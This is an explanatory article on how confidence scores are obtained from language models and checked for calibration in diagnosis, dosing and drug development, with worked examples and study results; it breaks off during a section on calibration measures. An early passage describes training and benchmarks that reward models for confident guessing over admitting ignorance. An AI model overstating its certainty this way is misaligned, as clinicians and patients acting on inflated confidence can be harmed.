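# Uncertainty estimates from language models in clinical and drug-development decisions: calibration, abstention and validation

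## Why a clinical or drug decision needs a probability as well as an answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Clinicians, patients and drug developers now consult these programs about decisions, such as which disease explains a patient's symptoms, how far to cut tonight's insulin, or which compound to make next. An uncertainty estimate is the probability, given alongside the program's output, that the output is right. Researchers study how to obtain this estimate, how to check it against outcomes, and at what value a person should take over. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they use AI for tasks such as keeping up with the literature and writing discharge notes, and 74% said they expect it to help with diagnosis.

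### What a language model produces

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this roughly as y = f(P(x, θ)), where x is the input, θ is the model's internal parameters, P gives the token probabilities, and f is the selection rule that turns them into the finished text y. The reader sees only y, so "Halve the dose" looks the same whether the token "halve" had a probability of 0.99 or 0.40. The probabilities also measure how likely each token is to come next, which is not quite the same as how likely the advice is to be sound.

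Training makes the text sound even more certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the analysis predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. A second stage could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers optimise for give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so the reward signal that developers build from their ratings favours those answers too.

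Readers often misjudge how likely a model's answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answer with an explanation and asked them to estimate that likelihood. The participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subject, guessed too high. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the answers were no more accurate. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old now, but the error lay in the readers' judgement, and it shrank when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal probability.

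The confidence number attached to a model's answer also needs checking. The researcher Maximin Lange described to Managed Healthcare Executive how a model would produce a fluent recommendation for a patient whose context was absent from its training, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

A confidence score is a number meant to give the probability that a particular model output is correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches observed accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its observed accuracy. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values.

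A confidence score can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it assigns 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.95 to each mistake, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor, because its average stated confidence is 98% and its accuracy is 70%. If it assigns 0.70 to all ten, its calibration is perfect but it has no discrimination, because the scores don't distinguish the mistakes from the correct answers. Predictive algorithms in medicine had this problem well before language models. *Calibration*, an article on those algorithms, points out that risk estimates can be too high for every patient even when the algorithm ranks patients well, and that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

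Abstention means that the system withholds an answer because its uncertainty is too high. Deferral is abstention in which the case goes to a named human or another system for the decision, and coverage is the share of cases that the system still answers itself. A system can hold back its mistakes only if they get lower confidence scores than its correct answers, a property called discrimination. *MedJev* (2026), which presents a model for reading medical images, gives an example of a usable score. Accuracy was 62% over all test cases and 93% over the 14% with the highest confidence scores. If the model answered only those cases, clinicians would have to take the other 86%.

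In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three low- and mid-priced models to rate their confidence from one to five on patients' photographs of skin conditions. The ratings were too high and at most weakly related to the difficulty of the case, so a confidence cut-off would do little to separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

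### Uncertainty that information removes, and variation that remains

A 60% confidence score can have two different causes, which call for different responses. Risk assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency distinguish uncertainty, which more or better data can reduce, from variability, a real spread in the world that data can describe but not reduce. The machine-learning literature calls the reducible part epistemic and the irreducible part aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the irreducible part with a fair coin, where no amount of context or training lets a model predict heads with better than 50% probability.

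The uncertainty from a missing kidney-function result is reducible. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a model that proposes a dose without the result has to allow for anything from healthy to failing kidneys. A blood test narrows that range. Uncertainty from a gap in the model's knowledge is also reducible. For example, if a drug reached the market after the model's training ended, the user can add its label to the prompt.

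Two patients of the same age and weight, with the same kidney function and history of blood clots, can take the same anticoagulant, and one bleeds while the other does not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note in *The threshold model revisited* that nobody can know beforehand how a treatment will harm or help an individual. The treatment decision therefore has to rest on data from groups.

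Drug development also has both. Before a compound reaches patients, laboratories measure how strongly it blocks hERG, an ion channel in the heart, because a strong block can disturb the heart's rhythm. These measurements vary between experiments, and according to *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models*, the resulting uncertainty can move a drug into a different risk class when it is carried through the model. Repeating the experiment reduces this uncertainty.

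Collecting more data does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between patients. *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics* shows this with simulated data on the antibiotic amikacin. A larger sample made the estimate of the average patient's concentration curve more precise, but the predicted range for a new patient stayed about as wide, because most of it came from variation between people.

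If more information could reduce the uncertainty, the sensible next step is often to get the missing fact. When the uncertainty comes from variation, further questions only waste time, and the clinician can either act on the odds or pick an option that is tolerable across the whole range of outcomes. A clinician can't tell from a score of 60% alone which kind of uncertainty they face.

Models are also poor at noticing that something is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in each of 500 medical exam questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose the substitute 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, so both models mostly picked wrong answers. The test is a little unfair, since the questions still contained all their clinical facts.

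The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not fixed. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, observes that what counts as irreducible depends on the class of models under consideration, since error that no straight-line model can remove may vanish with a curved one. Similarly, a genetic test might explain part of what looked like chance differences in drug response. Ou and colleagues find the division too crude for language models and prefer to trace uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the selection rule. Their approach helps engineers locate faults. For a clinical decision, the older division is still useful if "reducible" is taken to mean "reducible before the decision is due".

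### The treatment threshold

How sure does a clinician need to be? Pauker and Kassirer answered this for the simplest case, in which the choice is to treat or not and no further test is available. There are four possible outcomes, each with a value, or utility, on a common scale: treating a patient who has the disease (U1), treating one who does not (U2), leaving a patient with the disease untreated (U3), and leaving one without it untreated (U4). If p is the probability of disease, the expected utilities are:

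- treat: p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2
- do not treat: p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

Let B = U1 − U3, the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H = U4 − U2, the net harm of treating one who does not. The difference between the two lines is then p·B − (1 − p)·H. Treatment is the better choice when that difference is positive, which happens when

p > H / (H + B).

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. Where the benefit is nine times the harm, a 10% probability of disease is enough to justify treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two clinical examples: clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

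Suppose a toxic treatment has H = 4 and B = 1, so the threshold is 0.8. A model diagnoses 100 patients and gives each diagnosis a probability of 0.95. If those probabilities are correct, treating everyone helps 95 patients by one unit each and harms five by four units each, for a net gain of 75. But suppose only 70% of the diagnoses given 0.95 are correct. Then 70 patients gain one unit each and 30 lose four, for a net loss of 50, compared with zero for treating nobody. A clinician who trusts the score makes the wrong decision, because 0.95 is above the threshold but the true probability of 0.7 is below it. Ranking the 100 patients better would not help if every score stayed above 0.8, because the rule compares p with a fixed threshold.

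Underconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. If a model states 0.75 and is right 90% of the time, withholding treatment from 100 such patients forgoes a net gain of 50. Some miscalibration does no damage. When H = B, the threshold is 0.5, so 0.95 and 0.70 lead to the same action. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, discuss a definition under which miscalibration is "clinically harmful" if it makes a risk model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The case with a loss of 50 meets this definition. Mishra and colleagues would also count miscalibration as harmful wherever correcting it could substantially improve decisions.

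Gaps of nearly this size occur in practice. On the original 500 exam questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues recorded an average confidence of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and an accuracy of 0.71, which fall on either side of the 0.8 threshold. GPT-5 had an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.83. Even when the averages are close, a model can be overconfident on some kinds of cases. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was mildly underconfident overall, but when signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it was right 44% of the time at 73% confidence. That result is rough because it comes from nine trials, but the threshold applies to one patient at a time, and some patients will resemble those nine cases.

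The rule also explains why the single most likely diagnosis is not enough. A dangerous, treatable disease with a probability of 10% may be above its threshold while the most likely disease, at 60%, is below its own. A clinician therefore needs the whole differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could account for the findings, with some estimate of how likely each one is. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found them strongest on the final diagnosis and weakest on the differential, where failure rates often exceeded 80%. Those rates probably overstate the weakness, because one omission or wrong inclusion lost all credit and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. These choices do not as easily explain why the models did worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis.

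The same formula applies to exam-style grading. If a test takes no points off for wrong answers, H is zero, so the threshold is zero and the best policy is always to answer. Models tuned to such tests are then used in settings where H may be four times B.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a diagnostic test to the choice, which gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between, where the test is worth its risk. The rule for when a model should answer, ask or defer has much the same structure.

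Clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold, and one complaint is that H and B are hard to quantify. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by starting from p. It calculates (1 − p)/p, the number of times worse under-treating must be than over-treating for treatment to make sense. At a probability of 20%, under-treating must be four times worse, and the clinician and patient can discuss whether that is plausible without putting values on H and B. Overconfidence distorts this discussion. A stated probability of 0.95 implies that treatment is right even if over-treating is up to 19 times as bad as under-treating, whereas the true probability of 0.70 supports treatment only up to about 2.3 times.

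Djulbegovic and colleagues add that patients weigh harms differently. In their version of the formula, a patient who minds the treatment's harms twice as much needs twice the probability of disease to justify treatment. They also argue that the classic rule misleads where the outcome itself defines the disease. For example, when someone who has had a blood clot finishes the first months of anticoagulants, the diagnosis is already settled, and the decision to continue depends on the risk of another clot against the risk of bleeding. A model that reported 99% confidence in the original diagnosis would be giving the wrong probability for this decision, even if it were well calibrated.

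### The decisions covered

The same comparison of harm and benefit applies to deciding whether to accept a language model's output and act on it. Five such decisions recur below. Two involve a pharmacokinetic model, which describes how the concentration of a drug in the body changes over time. A population pharmacokinetic model also describes how that concentration varies between patients. The five decisions differ in how many people an error affects and how soon someone discovers it. A wrong insulin dose may show up in a glucose reading within hours, while a poor choice of compound can take years to discover.

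| Decision | What the probability refers to | Harm if the output is wrong | Benefit if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and triage | The patient has the named disease, or can safely wait | Needless treatment, or an urgent case sent home | Earlier treatment, less waiting |
| Dosing | The dose keeps the drug level or blood sugar in its target range | Toxicity, low blood sugar, or a dose that does nothing | Quicker control |
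| Choice of a pharmacokinetic model | The model predicts concentrations in new patients | Wrong doses for everyone whose regimen relies on it | Doses that suit different groups of patients |
| Choice of a compound | The compound is active and safe enough to pursue | Months of synthesis and testing on a failure | A usable candidate sooner |
| Evidence in a drug submission | The output is reliable enough for the specific question it helps to answer | An approval or a label that rests on an error | The same conclusion with less time or fewer trial participants |

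## How a confidence score is obtained from a language model

A confidence score can come from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens as it writes, its own statement of how sure it is, the agreement among several answers to the same question, its internal activity, or the text of its reasoning. Which of these a hospital or drug company can use often depends on its access to the model. Ou and colleagues separate black-box methods, which need only the text of the answers, from white-box methods, which need token probabilities or the model's internals. A customer using a model through a company's API, an interface that lets one program call another, gets the text and sometimes the token probabilities. Full access is available only with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

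| Method | What goes in | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | Text | A few tokens, or one more call |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | Text | Ten samples cost about ten answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, grouped by meaning | Text, in its simpler version | The same, plus comparing the answers |
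| Classifier on internal activity | The model's hidden states | Open weights and labelled answers | Almost none after training |
| Features of the reasoning text | Length, questions, signs of revision | Visible reasoning and labelled answers | Almost none after training |

Ou and colleagues also survey methods that train several versions of a model or treat its parameters as random. Most of these need full access to the model and a lot of computing, so customers of the large commercial models cannot use them.

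### Token probabilities

In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, and the probability of that letter can serve directly as the score. A longer answer has one probability per token, and the probability of the whole text is their product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

Here x is the question and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the answer. The product of the token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five tokens and 0.08 for fifty, though the longer answer may be just as reliable. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, changing the sign and exponentiating.

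In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter (the token probability). They compared the two scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Depending on the model, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability and 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

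For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, answers above the best cut-off on token probability were 98% correct, and those below it were 66% correct. With the best cut-off on stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. These results make both scores look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. The token-probability cut-off also rounded to 100%, so the useful differences between scores were all just below certainty, and a clinician who saw "99%" would not guess that the answer was one of the doubtful ones.

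The signal was weaker for small models on non-English questions. On questions from mainland China's licensing exam, AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

Confidence is even harder to measure for free text, because token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "500 mg twice daily" and "half a gram every 12 hours" are the same advice, but the probability is split between them. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* examined lists of possible diagnoses that language models had written for 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis had lower perplexity (was more predictable) than the average wrong one in about 90% of lists. It had lower perplexity than all the wrong ones in only about a quarter of lists, so perplexity is a poor way to pick the right diagnosis from a list.

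Token probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their APIs did not return them. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, requests to the GPT-5 series can return an error saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting them with reasoning switched off, but not when also requesting output in a fixed format. A user on Google's forum reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports and the companies may change course, but a product that depends on token probabilities could lose its confidence score with the next model upgrade.

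### Why a reasoning trace spoils the final token's probability

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. The useful quantity is the probability of the answer given the question alone, which is an average over all the traces r that the model might have written:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

A single run gives only P(y | x, r), the probability of the answer after one particular trace. Suppose that 60% of a model's possible traces conclude that a patient with kidney disease needs 500 mg of a drug, and 40% conclude 250 mg. Each trace ends by stating its dose, such as "so the dose should be 500 mg", and the model then copies that dose into its answer with a probability near 1. A single run therefore gives a probability near 1 for whichever dose its trace reached, and the 60% can't be recovered from it.

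*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the question from uncertainty after a given reasoning trace. A score for the second can still be useful if it estimates how likely the answer is to be right given that trace. But the final token's probability mostly measures whether the answer matches the trace.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how much reasoning reduces the usefulness of token probabilities as confidence scores in models that take both images and text. They rated each scoring method by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. On visual mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 64% right without reasoning and 70% when prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason got 80%. Across these three conditions, the rating for the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to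 0.22 to 0.01, so the most accurate version's token probabilities were almost no help in identifying its errors.

Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. To test whether the model was echoing its own conclusion, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 answers to questions about photographs, blanked out every mention of the final answer in the trace, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model reached without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. None of the four datasets was specifically clinical, and on one of them, a set of expert-level exam questions, the reasoning-trained model's score fell much less (from 0.45 to 0.36). The mechanism does not depend on images, though, so there is no obvious reason why dosing questions would be exempt.

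### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any model and adds a few tokens to the answer. But the stated number is itself generated text, so a model can write "90%" because such numbers often follow an answer, without having calculated anything. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the numbers were multiples of five, with typical values from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, and they stayed above 80 whether the answer was right or wrong. If the model uses a phrase such as "most likely" instead, somebody has to decide what number it stands for.

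A variant called P(True) avoids the round numbers. After the model has answered, a second prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This again requires token probabilities. Ou and colleagues found that self-evaluation worked better in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family, and better in the Qwen3 family than in Llama 3.2, so a good result with one model is weak evidence that the method will work with another. Reasoning had mixed effects. Welch and colleagues found that the ranking score of a yes-or-no self-check on the visual mathematics problems rose from 0.47 to 0.56 when they prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason, but was only 0.29 in the version trained to reason.

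### Agreement among repeated samples

A developer can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many answers match the most common one. Seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. The method needs only the model's text output, and it suits reasoning models because each sample has its own reasoning trace. The share of samples that reach a given answer estimates that answer's average probability across traces, which can't be determined from a single run.

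Welch and colleagues found this in practice. On the visual mathematics problems, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with a prompt to reason and 0.77 in the reasoning-trained model. They call agreement robust, which slightly overstates the result, because its score fell from 0.53 to 0.26 under the same kind of prompt when the task was to name the breed of a cat or dog.

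Ten samples also give a rough estimate. If six of ten agree, the true share could plausibly be between about 30% and 85%.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared agreement among repeated answers with stated confidence on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site. Four models each answered every case 20 times, stating their confidence as a percentage each time. The researchers also combined the two measures in a Top Weighted Score, which multiplies each option's share of the samples by the average confidence stated for it and takes the highest result. For example, if 12 of 20 samples choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48. The table gives AUROC for the confidence stated in the first sample, the most common answer's share of the samples, and the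 Top Weighted Score.

| Model | Accuracy of first answer | First stated confidence | Majority share | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The hybrid ranked first for three of the four models, but the evidence for it is weak. Han and colleagues devised and tested it on the same 94 cases, and the margins are small relative to the statistical uncertainty. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% interval was 0.73 to 0.92 for the hybrid and 0.68 to 0.90 for the majority share. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking once did better than either method.

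The hybrid also had the lowest calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) for GPT-5, at 0.10 compared with 0.21 for the majority share. Part of that gain may be arithmetic, because multiplying a share by a confidence below 100% always lowers it, which reduces calibration error when the scores are too high.

The main objection to sampling several answers is the time and tokens it takes. One answer from GPT-5 took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens on average, and ten took nearly 16 minutes and 64,000 tokens. Han and colleagues judged ten samples to be about enough. Since the samples are independent, a developer can run them in parallel to shorten the wait, but still pays for the same number of tokens.

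### Semantic entropy

Counting matches is easy when the answers are letters. When they are sentences, almost no two are identical, so a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) popularized a solution in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, which builds on a method three of them had published in 2023. They aimed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and then answer KRAS G12D on the next.

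The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

The full version calculates P(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version sets P(c) to the group's share of the samples, so it doesn't need token probabilities, and it performed about as well.

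Take an invented case. A patient's kidneys clear the blood at a quarter of the normal rate, and a model has to adjust an antibiotic whose usual dose is 1 g every 12 hours. Ten samples come back. Six recommend 500 mg every 12 hours, in various wordings. Three recommend 500 mg every 24 hours, and one leaves the dose unchanged. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

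Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It ranges from zero, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or 2.30, when no two do. A program that compared exact wording could easily find ten different strings here and report 2.30, even though six of the answers agree. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. If all four had different meanings, the majority share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would be 1.23.

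The entropy score does not reflect how dangerous the disagreement is. In this example, the single answer that leaves the dose unchanged may be the one that harms the patient, yet it adds the same 0.23 as a harmless variation would, so it makes sense to show the clinician the groups along with the score. An entropy of 0.90 is also not a probability of error, and converting it into one requires labelled cases.

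Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks and found an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wording and 0.70 for P(True). The models, such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, are old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

The grouping step can put answers in the wrong groups. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave an exact date and others only the year, and the method treated them as disagreeing. The same mistake can happen with dosing advice. "Reduce the dose to 500 mg" implies "reduce the dose", but the reverse does not hold, so the method puts them in separate groups. The opposite error would be worse. If the second model grouped "every 12 hours" with "every 24 hours", the score would not reflect a serious disagreement.

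Long texts such as discharge letters are harder to score, because two sampled letters may agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy for each claim. This separated true from false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes many more model calls.

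Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran the broadest clinical comparison, putting 1,810 exam questions to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote free-form answers that named one of four options, so the researchers could group ten samples by option without a second model to judge meaning. Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of discrimination and calibration. When the researchers repeated the sampling with more randomness, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Scores based on token probabilities did much worse.

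This result does not necessarily contradict the good results Bentegeac and colleagues got from token probabilities, because the two studies measured different things. Bentegeac and colleagues made the model answer in a short template and used the probability of one letter. Testoni and Calixto computed their score over the whole written answer, where most tokens reflect how the answer is worded. Two of their models also reasoned before answering. Testoni and Calixto excluded the reasoning trace from the calculation because this gave more reliable scores, but the answer's tokens still depended on it.

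### Ten identical wrong answers

Methods that measure disagreement between samples cannot detect an error that all the samples share. If all ten samples in the dosing example had wrongly recommended the full dose, there would be one group with a share of 1. The entropy would be −1 · ln 1 = 0 and the majority share would be 100%, the same values as for ten correct answers. This could happen if the model had learned an outdated rule or consistently overlooked the kidney result.

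*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent only if 15 random samples and the model's single most likely answer all have the same wrong meaning. With fewer samples, the answers are more likely to all agree by chance. For example, a model that gives the same wrong dose 80% of the time will give it in all of ten samples about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ = 0.11). More samples would show that this model's answers vary, but would not reveal an error that a model makes every time.

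Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect arbitrary errors, which vary between samples, and not errors that a model repeats consistently. In the ultrasound cases, Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate and most consistent of the models that Han and colleagues tested, got 70 cases right on its first answer and 68 by majority vote over 20 answers. Han and colleagues suggest that voting could not correct the model's errors because they tended to repeat. Some of the methods surveyed by Ou and colleagues reword the question between samples. This can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but a model that has learned a rule wrongly is likely to repeat the error however the question is worded.

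### Classifiers on the model's internal activity

A classifier trained on known mistakes has a chance of catching errors that repeat. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the standard form:

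p(wrong) = σ(w · u)

Here u is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To find w, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the hidden states, and fits the weights that best separate wrong answers from right ones. The probe can use the hidden state from after the model has answered or from before it starts. With the earlier state, a system could send a case to a clinician before the model has written anything.

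*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a linear probe had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.11 higher than token entropy and agreement among samples on medical questions. The probe only matched a self-check, which asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The self-check needs no labelled answers.

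Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, argue that most studies of hidden states compare them with weak alternatives. They combined the information available from the model's output into one strong score, then added the hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. For a developer who already has good output scores, that is a small improvement for a method that requires open weights and a labelled dataset.

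Probes can also fail when questions differ from those they were trained on. A clinical assistant may receive exam-style prose from a student, shorthand from a medical record and everyday language from a patient. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on one set of questions and applied it to others, its performance dropped. Semantic entropy avoids this source of error because it requires no training.

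### Features of the reasoning text

Reasoning models often write as if they were hesitating, with self-directed questions or a "Wait" before going back over a step. Testoni and Calixto tested whether these patterns predict errors. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in each reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They then fitted a linear regression on 40% of the questions the models had answered, to predict from these counts whether an answer was correct, and tested it on the other 60%.

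The three counts came close to semantic entropy in discrimination and calibration, using a single answer instead of ten samples, and clearly beat the scores based on token probabilities. Longer traces were associated with more errors in both models, but "wait" predicted errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B and correct answers in s1.1-32B. A developer therefore has to refit the weights for every model, and probably after every update. For s1.1-32B, the method also brought little improvement in the less common specialties.

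The method needs a visible reasoning trace, so Testoni and Calixto could not apply it to OpenAI's models because the company does not show one. It also depends on the model's writing style, so training a model to write shorter traces would change the counts without changing its reliability.

### Differences between specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto took 870 of their questions from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 from five less common fields, such as clinical psychology and speech-language pathology. They sorted all the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure, and other. The quality of semantic entropy varied by specialty and by question type, and no model was best across all of them.

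GPT-4.1's AUROC varied widely by specialty. It was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, although accuracy was about 90% in both. In speech-language pathology, where the model was least accurate, it answered 31% of four-option questions correctly and its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's calibration figures for GPT-4.1 are harder to believe. For speech-language pathology, it reports an average of 0.016 over two error measures, the calibration error and the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome. A model that was right 31% of the time and always stated 31% confidence would have no calibration error, but its average would still be about 0.11.

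A model's accuracy did not predict the quality of its confidence scores. In the run with more randomness, Llama-3.2-3B got 42% of the questions right and Llama-3.3-70B got 77%. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.87 and 0.86), although the smaller model had nearly three times the calibration error. On questions about procedures, the hardest type, the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate of the ten, at 72%, but its confidence scores had the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that chose a model for these questions by accuracy alone would have picked the one whose confidence scores were least useful for catching its mistakes.

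## How calibration is measured, and how well current models do

Testers check a model's calibration by running it on cases with known answers and comparing its confidence scores with how often it is right at each score. Suppose a model answers 200 clinical questions at 90% confidence and gets 140 (70%) right, then answers another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. It is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident by 20 percentage points at 90%.

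### Four measures and their blind spots

A reliability diagram plots this comparison. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and draws one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here one point, at (0.6, 0.6), is on the diagonal, and the other, at (0.9, 0.7), is below it, which means the model is overconfident in that bin. The diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident or underconfident. However, a point that stands for five answers looks the same as one that stands for 500 unless the tester scales the markers by the number of answers.

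Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total, and acc(m) and conf(m) are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. For the 300 answers,

ECE = (200/300) · |0.70 − 0.90| + (100/300) · |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.133.

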